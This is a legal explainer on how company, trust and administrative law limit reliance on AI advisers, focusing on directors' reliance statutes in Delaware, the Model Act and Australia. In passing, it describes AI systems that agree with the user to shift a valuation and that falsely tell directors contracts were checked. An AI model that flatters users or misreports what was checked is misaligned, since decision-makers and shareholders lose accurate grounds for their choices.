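# Legal limits on delegating judgment to AI advisers

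## What is the difference between taking advice, delegating and deciding?

The law gives certain powers specifically to company directors, judges, public officials, trustees and licensed professionals, and holds them responsible for how they use those powers. They have always taken advice, and some of it now comes from AI advisers. An AI adviser is an AI system whose analysis or recommendation a person uses in making a decision for which that person is legally responsible. Company law, trust law, professional regulation, administrative law and data protection law all limit how far such a person may rely on the system. The limits concern when relying on it protects the decision-maker, which judgments the decision-maker must make personally, and when signing the system's recommendation counts as making a decision.

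Suppose an AI system analyses the medical records of a warehouse worker with a back injury, and its output is that the worker is fit for full duties and needs no further treatment. Four people receive the same analysis. A director of the warehouse company must vote on whether to settle the worker's compensation claim. A judge must decide that claim if it goes to trial. A benefits officer must decide whether the worker's disability payments continue, and a doctor employed by the worker's health insurer must decide whether an operation is medically necessary.

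All four can use the page as advice. A person who takes advice keeps the decision. The benefits officer, for example, reads the analysis, weighs it against the rest of the file, and can still reach the opposite conclusion. Delegating gives someone else the power to decide. If the company's board authorises a claims manager to settle any case below a certain sum, the manager's settlement binds the company, and no director needs to open the file. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chief Justice Bell of New South Wales sets out the Australian statute on delegation, under which a delegate's use of a power is "as effective as if the directors had exercised it".

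Under full automation, no person decides the case. The benefits agency connects the AI system to its payment software, the system classifies the worker as fit, the payments stop and a letter goes out. That outcome has legal force only if the law governing the benefit allows decisions to be made without a person.

Real systems fall at many points between these cases. NHS Resolution, which runs indemnity schemes for England's National Health Service (NHS), describes a range from "assistive" tools, which support a clinician's decision, to "autonomous" ones, which work without direct human oversight. Its guidance treats AI as a support for clinical judgment unless someone has explicitly authorised more. The law firm Freshfields describes a range that extends to systems that decide and act under human supervision, where the supervisor can stop the system but does not weigh each case. Advice can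 also become automation without any change to the software. A benefits officer who clicks "agree" on two hundred files a day is only nominally taking advice, so in several fields the legal question is whether the reviewer had the authority, information and time to change the outcome.

### Two meanings of "non-delegable"

Lawyers use the word "non-delegable" for two different rules. Under one, the office-holder must do the judging in person. If a judge lets a clerk decide the injured worker's claim, the parties have not had a judgment from the person the law appointed to give one, even if the clerk got the answer right. Directors owe a related duty. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires each director to exercise independent judgment. Australia's statute has no direct equivalent, as Bell notes, but directors there breach a duty if they act "blindly at the direction of another person".

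A related rule is the old common-law maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate may not delegate further. The reasoning is that whoever conferred the power, whether a legislature, the founder of a trust or a company's members, chose a particular person to hold it. Courts treat the maxim as a presumption, which express or implied permission in the statute or deed can override. The Australian statute expressly allows directors to delegate any of their powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person", unless the company's constitution provides otherwise. The benefits officer needs similar permission before handing the worker's case to an outside contractor.

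The duty to judge in person therefore covers a case that the rules on formal delegation do not, that of a director who simply votes as an adviser recommends. When a board delegates openly, it transfers the power to decide, and everyone can see who holds it. This director formally keeps that power but leaves the thinking to the adviser. An AI adviser makes this easy because its output arrives fully reasoned and ready to adopt.

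Under the other rule called "non-delegable", the person who owes a duty may give the work to somebody else but stays liable if whoever does it is careless. The modern English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl had a swimming lesson with her class during school hours. The education authority, Essex County Council, had engaged an independent contractor, which supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. The girl got into difficulties in the water and suffered a serious brain injury. She alleged that the teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent, and that the council was liable although it employed neither of them. The lower courts struck out the allegation that the council owed her a non-delegable duty, but the Supreme Court restored it.

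Someone who hires an independent contractor does not ordinarily pay for the contractor's carelessness. Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, explained why a school may be different. "The work required to perform such a duty may well be delegable", he wrote, but the duty itself remains the defendant's. Leaving aside older cases about highways and hazardous work, he found five features in the cases where courts had imposed such a duty:

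- The claimant is a patient or a child, or for some other reason especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
- A relationship between the two already exists, which places the claimant in the defendant's care and from which a court can infer a positive duty to protect.
- The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
- The defendant has delegated to a third party a function that is integral to the duty, together with the care of the claimant and the control that goes with it.
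- The third party has been negligent in that very function, and not in some side matter.

Lord Sumption wanted to keep the exception from displacing the general rule, and his examples show the exception's limits. A school that has only to arrange transport is not liable for the taxi firm's driving. A hospital was not liable for an independent laboratory's analysis of a tissue sample, because the patient was not in that hospital's care. The laboratory case is the closest to AI diagnosis. By the same reasoning, a hospital that uses an outside AI service to analyse its own patient's scan is in a much weaker position to deny liability than one that merely passes on a scan for a patient it is not treating.

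The two rules also lead to different remedies. If the insurer's doctor has a duty to judge in person and rubber-stamps the AI output, the refusal is defective even if the operation was unnecessary. The rule in *Woodland* applies only after carelessness has injured someone, and the claimant gets damages.

### Why an AI system is neither an agent nor a delegate

Computer scientists call a program that perceives its environment and acts towards a goal an "agent", and vendors now sell "AI agents". Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn against carrying the legal meaning over to software. In law, agency is a relationship between persons. The usual American definition comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of the common law that judges often follow, although it does not bind them. Agency arises when one person, the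 principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent owes the principal loyalty.

Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* reports that the commentary to the Restatement classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which can be neither principals nor agents. This is because they fall outside the definition of a person, which covers individuals, government bodies, and organisations or other entities that can hold legal rights and incur obligations. Intelligence is not one of the criteria. A company qualifies without a mind of its own because a statute allows it to own property, make contracts and answer claims in court. Animals do not qualify, although the commentary acknowledges that they have purposes and aversions.

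The Restatement's drafters left room for change with the words "at present", and Powell argues for using it. Powell says the drafters had in mind automated programs, which follow instructions in structured settings, whereas autonomous systems can plan and respond to events that nobody anticipated. Powell argues that the law should recognise this autonomy as a ground for personhood. Powell's fallback is a scheme by the law professor Shawn Bayern, in which the legal person would be a limited liability company controlled by software and with no human members. Legislatures could prevent this by amending their company statutes. Both are proposals for changing the law, not descriptions of how courts treat AI advisers now. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) reject AI systems as candidates for legal personhood, call them "non-personal agents" and attribute their conduct to identifiable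 human principals.

Companies have occasionally announced AI board members. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, gave a board seat in 2014 to an algorithm named Vital, though Bell points out that Vital was never legally a director and could observe but not vote. In Australia, only a human aged at least 18 can be a director. An AI system also cannot be a "shadow director", someone the board never appointed but whose wishes it habitually follows. A company can be a shadow director because it is a person in law, which an AI system is not.

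The same reasoning applies to delegation. The Australian statute lets directors delegate to "any other person", and because a program is not a person, Bell concludes that directors have no power to delegate to AI. The case is harder when the board properly delegates to a human manager who then lets an AI system do the job. Bell leaves open whether that is, in substance, an impermissible delegation to the AI. The maxim against sub-delegation suggests that it could be, at least where the manager is involved in name only.

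### Who answers for the output

If the system is an instrument, its user is the one who has acted. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, compares a program that enters into transactions to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. The user bears the consequences of a malfunction, even one that neither the user nor the designer foresaw. DeMott contrasts this with an employer, who may escape liability when an employee goes off on a "frolic" and injures someone outside the scope of the job. The user of a program does not have this defense, because software cannot go on a frolic.

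Air Canada tried a version of that excuse after its website chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available. The airline refused to give the discount, and when the customer brought a claim, it argued in essence that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives". The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), as Desai and Riedl recount. The tribunal handles small disputes and sets no binding precedent, but a US federal appeals court took a similar view of software in August 2026. Amazon had objected to Perplexity's AI-powered browser, which used Amazon's website on customers' behalf. According to *When the machine gets you in trouble*, a post on the legal blog internetcases, the court treated the customer as the person who accessed the site and the browser as the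 tool.

English lawyers reach much the same conclusion through the law of negligence. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body of judges and practitioners, issued a legal statement titled *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published* explains that the taskforce is industry-led and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls. One of the statement's starting points is vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong. The rule applies only when another person has committed a wrong. An AI system is not a person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it, although, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes, an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently.

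According to the statement, anyone who owes a non-delegable duty in the *Woodland* sense is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm that the duty exists to prevent, even if they were not negligent in allowing its use. The taskforce gives the example of an NHS Trust, the public body that runs a hospital. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that a trust cannot escape liability for a defective diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, though it may seek a contribution from the developer afterwards.

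This fits *Woodland* a little awkwardly, because Lord Sumption's list requires a negligent third party and a program cannot be negligent. A court can treat a careless developer as that third party, but if everyone took proper care and the output was still wrong, it would have to extend the rule or dismiss the claim. Very few AI cases have reached English judges (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*), so they have had little occasion to choose, and the taskforce's statement does not bind them.

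An individual professional's position differs from the hospital's. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a clinician who reasonably relied on a tool that turned out to be wrong would probably deny any breach of duty, and the injured patient might then have to pursue the tool's developer or supplier. A professional who remains responsible for a decision has to justify it, and one who used the tool carefully may be able to do so.

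### Terms that decide how much protection a person gets

A fiduciary is a person, such as a director or trustee, who must use a power with care and loyalty for the benefit of others. As a fiduciary, the warehouse director may not vote to fight the worker's claim in order to protect a personal bonus. A duty of care is narrower, and requires a person to be as careful as a reasonable person would be in the same position. A doctor's care is compared with that of other competent doctors.

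Reliance protection shields a decision-maker who reasonably and in good faith relied on a qualified adviser. Statutes set conditions on who can count as the adviser, and the decision-maker is usually expected to have assessed the advice. The business judgment rule covers the decision itself. Courts do not second-guess a business decision, even one that loses the company money, if the directors acted in good faith, without a conflict of interest and on an informed basis.

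Of the four people who received the analysis of the worker's records, only the director can invoke the business judgment rule. Judges are generally immune from claims for damages, but a party can appeal a judgment that someone else really wrote. A court or tribunal can overturn the benefits officer's decision without the officer paying anything, while the insurer's doctor may have to answer to a licensing board. The rules also vary by country. European Union data protection law gives people rights against certain decisions based solely on automated processing, but US federal law has no general equivalent.

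## Can an AI system count as an expert on whom directors may rely?

The reliance statutes in the United States and Australia protect directors who rely on other people and firms, and an AI system is neither. Directors therefore cannot treat the system itself as an expert under these statutes, but an employee, bank or consultant who used AI may still qualify as one.

Suppose a company's managers want to buy a smaller rival for $400 million. An AI system processes the rival's accounts, contracts and market data, and estimates that the rival is worth between $410 million and $450 million. The board approves the deal. Within a year, the rival's largest customer cancels its contract, using a termination right that the system missed, and the business is worth half of what the company paid. Shareholders sue the directors for carelessness.

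The valuation could have reached the board in several ways. The directors may have asked the AI system themselves. A finance manager may have run the system and reported the result. Or the company may have hired an investment bank, which used the system and then signed, in its own name, an opinion that the price was fair.

### What section 141(e) requires

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a director who relies in good faith on certain sources is "fully protected" from liability. The section covers members of the board and its committees but does not mention officers, so it protects a chief executive only for decisions made as a director.

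The good faith condition applies whatever the source of the advice. A board that kept rewording its question until the AI system's valuation range included the agreed price would not meet this condition, whether or not the system counted as an expert.

The section then lists the sources, which include "the records of the corporation" and any information, opinion, report or statement that the company's officers, employees or board committees present to it. The text sets no test for these insiders' competence or for how the company chose them. A finance manager's report qualifies fairly easily, though a director who knew that the manager did not understand the valuation would struggle to show good faith.

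A report from an outsider ("any other person") must meet two more conditions. The director must reasonably believe that its subject is within the outsider's "professional or expert competence", and someone must have selected the outsider with reasonable care on the company's behalf. Because the first condition depends on the director's reasonable belief, a board that hires an apparently well-qualified bank keeps its protection even if the bank's team turns out to be incompetent.

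The main obstacle to treating an AI system as the expert is the word "person" in section 141(e), which covers organisations as well as human beings. Section 141(b) requires every director to be a "natural person", but section 141(e) leaves out "natural", so a bank or an accounting firm can count. The general definition, in the Delaware Code's *Interpretation of Statutes* chapter, covers corporations, firms, partnerships and similar bodies "as well as individuals". Because the definition uses the word "includes", a lawyer could argue that the list is open. Unlike a program, though, everything on the list is either a human being or an organisation of human beings.

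A draft Delaware bill suggests that the word "person" covers software only when a statute says so. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, June 2026) proposed a new kind of business, the artificial intelligence company, which an AI agent would manage. The bill's definition of "person" adds an AI agent, but only "when used with respect to the manager". That addition would hardly be necessary if the ordinary meaning of "person" already covered software.

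A better argument treats the AI system's vendor as the expert, since a vendor is a company and so counts as a person. Slone (2026) argues along these lines in *No Corporate AI Statute?* for Oklahoma, whose reliance provision closely follows Delaware's. Slone concludes that directors who rely in good faith on information and reports from AI vendors keep the protection of the business judgment rule if their reliance is reasonable. Slone adds that blind reliance will probably never be reasonable, and that directors should never let AI be the sole decision-maker.

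That argument is stronger for some vendors than for others. A firm of valuation specialists that built and tested the system, and issues reports under its own name, is presenting an opinion in its own field. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot is expert in building language models, which is a different skill from valuing companies. It is also doubtful that the developer has "presented" anything to the corporation when a director types a question and the program returns a figure. If the terms of service warn users not to treat the output as professional advice, it will be even harder for a director to claim to have reasonably believed in the developer's expertise.

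Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, has added a limit that is not in the text of section 141(e). *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2010) explains that the court has confined the section's protection to claims of carelessness and refused it to directors with a personal interest in the deal. In *Valeant v. Jerney* (2007), a director who had voted with colleagues to award themselves bonuses cited advice from compensation consultants in his defense. The court made him repay the entire $3 million bonus, with interest. Uebler thinks this limit is a mistake. While it stands, a director who owns shares in the rival cannot claim the section's protection for relying on a valuation of that company, whether a person or an AI system produced it.

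### How shareholders can defeat the protection

The protection is strong when a human expert is involved, as the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) shows. In 1995 Disney's board approved an employment agreement for Michael Ovitz after taking advice from a financial expert, Graef Crystal. When Ovitz left, he received a large payout under the agreement. Crystal later admitted that nobody had calculated the total cost of the severance terms, and said he wished they had. The court accepted that this figure was important and could have been calculated from available information.

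It still upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' complaint. The complaint itself showed that the directors had relied on an expert, and the law presumes that such reliance is proper. Crystal's regrets did not rebut the presumption. The shareholders could try again, but they would have to allege specific facts, and the court gave six examples of what those facts might show:

- The directors did not in fact rely on the expert.
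- Their reliance was not in good faith.
- They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's professional competence.
- The company did not take reasonable care in selecting the expert, and the directors were to blame for that.
- Some important and available piece of information was so obvious that failing to consider it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised or left out.
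- The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

Shareholders suing over the acquisition would have the most grounds to challenge the directors' reliance on the AI system if the directors had questioned it themselves. The saved conversation might show that the board had settled on the price before consulting the system, or that it ignored a warning in the output. Shareholders could also easily challenge the system's competence and how it was selected if the directors had used whichever chatbot was on their phones.

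The missed termination right would come under the ground about obvious information. *Brehm* suggests that shareholders seldom win on this ground against a board with a human adviser. Neither Crystal nor the directors calculated the cost of Ovitz's severance, which required only arithmetic, and the complaint still failed. The directors would probably be safe if the bank overlooked the termination right. But if it went unnoticed when they consulted an AI system themselves, they would have no expert and so no presumption of proper reliance on one. They could still invoke the business judgment rule, but they would have to defend their own preparation.

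The difference also affects how long the case lasts. According to Uebler, a court can dismiss a claim of carelessness before trial if the complaint shows that an expert advised the board and contains no specific facts that undermine the board's reliance on the advice. If the complaint mentions no expert, the directors have to present evidence of their reliance at trial.

### The Model Act's wider and narrower wording

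Many other American states base their company statutes on the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that an American Bar Association committee maintains. Siewe reports in *The Model Business Corporation Act at 75* that thirty-six jurisdictions have adopted the Act in whole or in part, and that it governs more corporations than Delaware's statute does.

New Hampshire's reliance rule is stricter than Delaware's about insiders. A director may rely on an employee only if the director reasonably believes that the employee is "reliable and competent" in the work or the information concerned. To rely on a finance manager's report that used an AI tool to value an acquisition, a director would therefore need a reason to think that the manager can value a company with that tool, which Delaware's text does not separately require.

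The rule is wider for outsiders in one respect. It covers lawyers, accountants and "other persons retained by the corporation", on matters within their expert competence or on which "the particular person merits confidence". The last phrase allows for trust earned without formal expertise, and it comes closer to recognising a track record than anything in section 141(e). But it still refers to a person retained by the corporation.

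The Model Act also expressly limits reliance based on what the director already knows. Mississippi's version, which FindLaw reproduces, lets a director rely on others only if the director "does not have knowledge that makes reliance unwarranted". A director who remembers that the same AI system invented a figure in last quarter's board papers has such knowledge, at least until someone has checked the new figures.

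### Australia's independent assessment

Section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act gives directors less protection than Delaware law does. If a director meets the section's conditions, the court presumes that the reliance was reasonable, but the director is not "fully protected" because the other side can prove otherwise.

A director may rely on an employee whom the director believes on reasonable grounds to be reliable and competent, on a professional adviser or expert acting within that person's competence, on another director or officer acting within their authority, or on a board committee on which the director did not serve. The reliance must be in good faith. Unlike section 141(e), the provision also requires the director to have made "an independent assessment of the information or advice", taking into account the director's knowledge of the corporation and the complexity of its structure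 and operations.

Bell reads section 189 as requiring the expert to be a person who gave or prepared the advice. That person may use AI, but the director may then also have to believe that the person is competent to use it responsibly. Bell concludes that section 189 does not guarantee a safe harbour for a director who relies on AI output, even when the output comes through an employee or professional adviser.

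Bell has more trouble with the independent assessment. A director may be unable to find out what data an AI system used or how it reached its output, and Bell asks how anyone can then assess its advice. The difficulty is real, though it varies with the advice. A valuation usually rests on forecasts of cash flow, a discount rate that marks down money due in the future, and the prices of comparable deals. An experienced director can test each of these against what the company knows of the market without understanding how the system works, much as a director can test a banker's figures. But the director cannot see what the system left out. The range of $410 million to $450 million doesn't show that the system overlooked a clause in the rival's biggest contract, so a serious assessment would include asking who had checked the contracts.

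Different provisions apply if the board delegates the decision itself. Section 198D allows directors to delegate their powers, but not to an AI system. If the board authorises the finance manager to agree a price of up to $400 million, the directors are responsible under section 190 for what the manager does as if they had done it themselves. They escape that responsibility only if they believed on reasonable grounds, throughout, that the manager would comply with the duties of a director and with the company's constitution. They must also have believed in good faith and on reasonable grounds, after proper inquiry if the circumstances called for it, that the manager was reliable and competent in relation to the power.

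Bell asks whether "reliable and competent" would refer to the delegated task, the use of AI, or both, but does not answer. Both seems the better answer, because a manager who negotiates well but cannot spot a comparable deal invented by the AI is not competent to set a price with its help. Bell says directors would have to justify their trust given AI's known weaknesses, including bias, false confidence, a tendency to agree with the user, and hallucination (plausible but made-up output). The justification would depend on the decision and the system. Trust in a closed system that draws on a curated database would be easier to justify than trust in an open one.

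Bell suggests that boards adopt a policy requiring management to report whether and how it used AI to prepare board papers, what checks it made, and whether it considers the results reliable. Such a policy helps directors only if they act on the answers. In *ASIC v Adler* (2002), which Bell quotes, the court held that directors may rely on management without verification unless they know, or with ordinary care should know, of facts that make the reliance unreasonable. A note in the board papers that nobody checked an AI valuation would be such a fact.

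### The three valuations compared

The table shows how each condition applies to the $400 million purchase, assuming the directors acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the deal.

| Condition | Directors ask the AI system | Finance manager uses AI and reports | Bank uses AI and signs its opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware: a source that the statute lists | No, unless the vendor itself presented the valuation | Yes, an employee | Yes, a firm is a "person" |
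| Delaware: reasonable belief in expert competence | No person to assess, except perhaps the vendor | No separate condition | Yes, if valuing companies is the bank's business |
| Delaware: selection with reasonable care | Careful choice of software does not meet it; careful choice of a vendor might | No separate condition | Yes, if the company chose the bank carefully |
| Model Act: competent employee or retained adviser | No, except perhaps a retained vendor | Only with a reasonable belief in the manager's competence | Yes, if the company retained the bank |
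| Australia: advice that a qualifying person gave or prepared | No, except perhaps from a vendor | Yes, if the directors have reasonable grounds to trust the manager | Yes, within the bank's competence |
| Australia: independent assessment | Difficult, and no use without a qualifying person | The directors must still make one | The directors must still make one |

The employee's report is the uncertain case. A manager who rebuilds the forecast, reads the main contracts and explains where the AI system's figures looked wrong has clearly prepared a report. But on a literal reading of the statutes, even a manager who forwards the output unread has "presented" it in Delaware and "given" it in Australia. Shareholders would then challenge the directors' reliance rather than the source. In Delaware, they would argue that directors who knew the manager had merely passed the figure on could not have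 relied on it in good faith. In Australia, they would dispute the directors' grounds for believing the manager competent.

The bank can meet every condition that concerns the source, and none of the statutes specifies how an expert must work. Bankers already use databases and spreadsheets that other people built. But a board relies on a bank for its skill in valuing companies, and a bank that copies an AI system's valuation range into a letter has not used that skill. Directors who know this can hardly say they believed they were getting an expert opinion. They would do well to ask what the system did and what the bank's staff checked.

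The same figure, with the same mistake in it, can thus leave the directors exposed or protected depending on who signed it.

### Could the valuation be a company record?

Delaware's statute might also protect directors who rely on an AI valuation as a company record. It covers reliance on "the records of the corporation" and sets no condition about who made them. If saving the valuation to the company's files were enough to make it a record, it would not have to come from a person whom the directors reasonably believed competent and who had been selected with care.

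Section 141 does not define "records", and the argument has some force for routine work. An AI system that posts invoices to a ledger does what a clerk used to do, and it would be strange if the ledger stopped being a company record because software made the entries. The June 2026 draft bill would go further within a regulatory sandbox, a trial scheme in which approved businesses operate under relaxed rules. There, "record" would include everything that an AI agent "receives as input or creates as output".

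Applied to the valuation, though, the argument is too broad. A bank's opinion also goes into the company's files. If filing were enough, directors could rely on any expert's report as a record, and the conditions about competence and careful selection would have no effect. Courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless, and the Delaware Code requires them to read words in context.

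The context suggests that "records" means something closer to account books. The heading of section 141 mentions "reliance upon books", although Delaware's headings are not part of the law. Better evidence comes from *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), where the Delaware Supreme Court described this part of the section as covering "books and records of the company", in a passage that Uebler quotes. The draft bill also supports this reading, because its broad definition applies only to the sandbox rules. Its separate chapter on AI companies defines "record" without mentioning AI output.

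A sensible rule would distinguish records of what has happened from opinions about what something is worth. The directors could rely on an AI-kept ledger for how much cash their company had available to buy the rival. Saving an outside valuation would not make it a record. The rival's accounts would not qualify either, because before the purchase they are not the buyer's records.

The argument that directors may rely on an AI system has little basis in some other statutes. Mississippi's version of the Model Act protects reliance on financial statements and other data only if a listed person "prepared or presented" them, and Australia's section 189 similarly requires information to come from a person.

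### What a human expert offers that an AI system may not

The signature matters a great deal in law, and it also gives directors practical assurances. Directors trust a bank's valuation partly because its staff have relevant qualifications and experience. They also know that the company may be able to sue the bank, that the bank has a reputation to lose, and that its staff will answer questions. An AI system, its vendor and a record of tests can each provide some of these assurances.

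Qualifications are the easiest to replace. An AI system generally cannot hold a professional licence, and Morrison Foerster describes a Delaware law, effective from April 2026, under which no AI agent may be licensed as a nurse or physician. But a licence is only indirect evidence that someone does good work, and a testing record could be better evidence. The vendor could run the system on several hundred past acquisitions and publish how its valuations compared with what the businesses later earned. Few banks could do the same for an individual banker.

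Such tests have limits in this field, where there is often no correct answer to mark the system against. In a passage that Uebler quotes, the Court of Chancery described a company's value as "not a point on a line, but a range of reasonable values", and experts can defend very different figures from the same data. Past deals may also have been in the system's training data, so good results could reflect memory as much as skill. Results for last year's version do not establish much about this year's.

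Liability is harder to supply. The AI system owns nothing, so the company would have to sue the vendor, and how much it recovered would depend on the contract. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that giving an AI system a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Nay, who runs the AI business Norm Ai, has a commercial interest in the question. The June 2026 draft would certainly help a claimant in one way, by presuming that an AI company knows any fact that its AI agent possesses or can derive. An AI company that had processed the rival's contracts and sold the $400 million valuation would have to rebut the presumption that it knew about the termination right.

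The AI company might be unable to pay, however. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that the bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said it seeks to protect the owners of AI companies from liability for what the AI does. The draft requires each company to hold a minimum amount of capital, set by Delaware's Secretary of State. Unless that amount or the company's insurance was very large, the two together would cover little of a $200 million loss.

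The vendor has a reputation too, and could lose many customers after one widely publicised failure. Human experts do not always have better incentives. A bank whose fee depends on the deal going through has a reason to find the price fair. An AI system has no fee to earn, but its tendency to agree with the user can push the valuation in the same direction, particularly if the board's question mentions the price management wants to pay.

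An AI system will answer directors' questions at any hour and for as long as they like, but it can tell them that someone checked the customer contracts for termination rights when no one did, and they may have no way of knowing. A banker who falsely said the same would have misled the client and might have to answer for it. Directors can get around this problem by asking for the clauses and having a lawyer read them, which brings a person back into the process.

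### Should the statutes change?

Those who think reliance on AI differs in kind can point to that last exchange. When a court excuses directors who relied on a bank, the bank may still be liable for its work. If a court excused directors who relied on an AI system, the shareholders might have nobody to sue. A bank can also refuse to sign, which warns the board that something is wrong, whereas an AI system may offer a more agreeable figure when a director rewords the question. The system's reasoning may also be impossible to reconstruct, leaving a court little to examine except the directors' own conduct.

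However, the argument about liability is weaker than it looks, because section 141(e) does not require the expert to be insured, solvent or liable to the company. In *Brehm* the court protected the directors because they were entitled to rely on Crystal, and it did not ask whether the company could recover the money from him.

The reasons for protecting directors also have little to do with who gave the advice. Uebler starts from the premise that no director can be an expert on every issue that reaches a modern board, and quotes a 1996 Delaware judgment, *Gagliardi v. TriFoods*, on directors' incentives. Directors usually own a small part of the company, so they gain little when a risky investment succeeds. If they were liable for the whole loss when one failed, they would turn down risks that shareholders want them to take. This reasoning applies whether a valuation comes from a bank or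 from software. If an AI system had a better record on such valuations than the available banks, a rule that protected directors only when they used a bank could push them towards worse advice.

Writing in Australia in 2020, Natania Locke and Helen Bird predicted that more and more information and advice would have no human author. In a passage that Bell quotes, they wrote that the reliance provisions might therefore become "unnecessarily restrictive or in need of amendment".

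Amending the statutes would be better than interpreting "person" to include AI systems. A court that adopted that interpretation would still have to decide what an AI system's "professional or expert competence" was and what careful selection meant. A legislature could answer both questions directly. It could require evidence that the particular version of the system performs well on the particular kind of task, a written record of why the company chose it, and a named individual who checked the inputs. It could also adopt Australia's requirement that directors independently assess the advice. Delaware doesn't require this for human experts, but it would matter more where nobody is accountable for the advice.

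The draft bill on AI companies might change the position indirectly. Delaware's general definition of "person" includes companies, so it would cover an AI company. If the bill became law, a board could argue that a valuation from an AI company came from "any other person", even though no human had worked on it and section 141(e) had not been amended. The board would still have to show that it reasonably believed the AI company was competent and that it chose the company with care. The scheme would also be small at first, because a state committee would have to approve each participant and the sandbox would last 30 months.

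No legislature or court has yet settled the question. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) describes three changes, to sections 242, 275 and 312, that took effect on August 1, 2026. None of them alters section 141(e). The American Bar Association's *MBCA Newsletter* (2025) lists the committee's recent and pending work on the Model Act, including appraisal rights, mergers, dissolution and the inspection of company books, but nothing on AI or reliance. No known ruling decides whether section 141(e) covers an AI system's output. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that by mid-May 2026 Delaware's courts had not even decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risks.

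Delaware has widened the class of experts before. Until 1987, section 141(e) named only independent certified public accountants and carefully selected appraisers as outside experts, and in *Van Gorkom* the Delaware Supreme Court treated legal advice as falling outside it. The legislature then added "any other person". Uebler recounts a later case in which the directors had relied on their lawyers before 1987, so the question arose whether the amendment had created a new defence or clarified an old one. The courts found for the directors on other grounds and never answered it. If the legislature later amends the statute to include AI, directors who approve an acquisition today in reliance on an AI valuation could face the same uncertainty about whether the amendment covers them.

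## How do courts treat directors and executives who follow AI advice?

Courts have so far judged directors and executives who use AI by the same rules as those who do not, though few cases address the subject. The two that do so most directly were both decided in March 2026. *ASIC v Bekier*, from the Federal Court of Australia, concerned directors' duty of care, and *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, from Delaware's Court of Chancery, concerned a broken contract. Neither decided whether the business judgment rule protects a director who adopts an AI system's recommendation. Earlier decisions suggest that it can, if the director actually made a decision and had reasons for it.

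### What *ASIC v Bekier* decided

Star Entertainment Group, an Australian casino company, dealt with junket operators, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to casinos. Its customers also gambled with China UnionPay bank cards, in transactions disguised as hotel and entertainment expenses. The judge concluded that senior management "lied to its bankers", according to *Section 180 in action*, an account of the case by the law firm Mallesons. In December 2022 the companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued eleven of Star's directors and executives under section 180(1) of the Corporations Act, which requires the care and diligence of a reasonable person in the same position.

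Two executives admitted liability and settled. Hanrahan (2026), in *ASIC and The Star*, reports that Justice Michael Lee found two others in breach, the former chief executive, Matt Bekier, on four of ASIC's seven allegations and the former general counsel and company secretary, Paula Martin, on all three against her. Bekier and Martin had failed to tell the board about serious risks, or to act on risks they knew of. In June the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and disqualified him for six years, and fined Martin A$400,000 and disqualified her for seven, according to Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues (2026), in *ASIC v Bekier*. Both are appealing against the finding of liability.

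ASIC lost against all seven non-executive directors, who sat on the board but did not run the business. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that they were entitled to rely on the chief executive and the general counsel to tell them about serious risks, and neither did. Some of the relevant facts were in the board papers, but sometimes only in an appendix or an understated line of the chief executive's report.

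Lee restated the rule in *ASIC v Adler* that directors may rely on management without checking unless they know or should know of a reason not to. Directors must inquire once something has made them suspicious or would have made a prudent director suspicious. Lee expected the scrutiny that "befits supervision", which is less than running the business would demand. But Bell notes that directors cannot rely on management's advice instead of examining for themselves an important matter that belongs specifically to the board. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), for example, the court held that directors must understand the financial statements they approve.

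The non-executive directors had also argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when critical papers arrived minutes before it began. Lee rejected this argument because a board can control what management sends it (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026, *The role of AI in corporate governance*). The directors still won the case because what they actually knew would not have prompted a careful director to investigate.

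### What Justice Lee said about AI summaries

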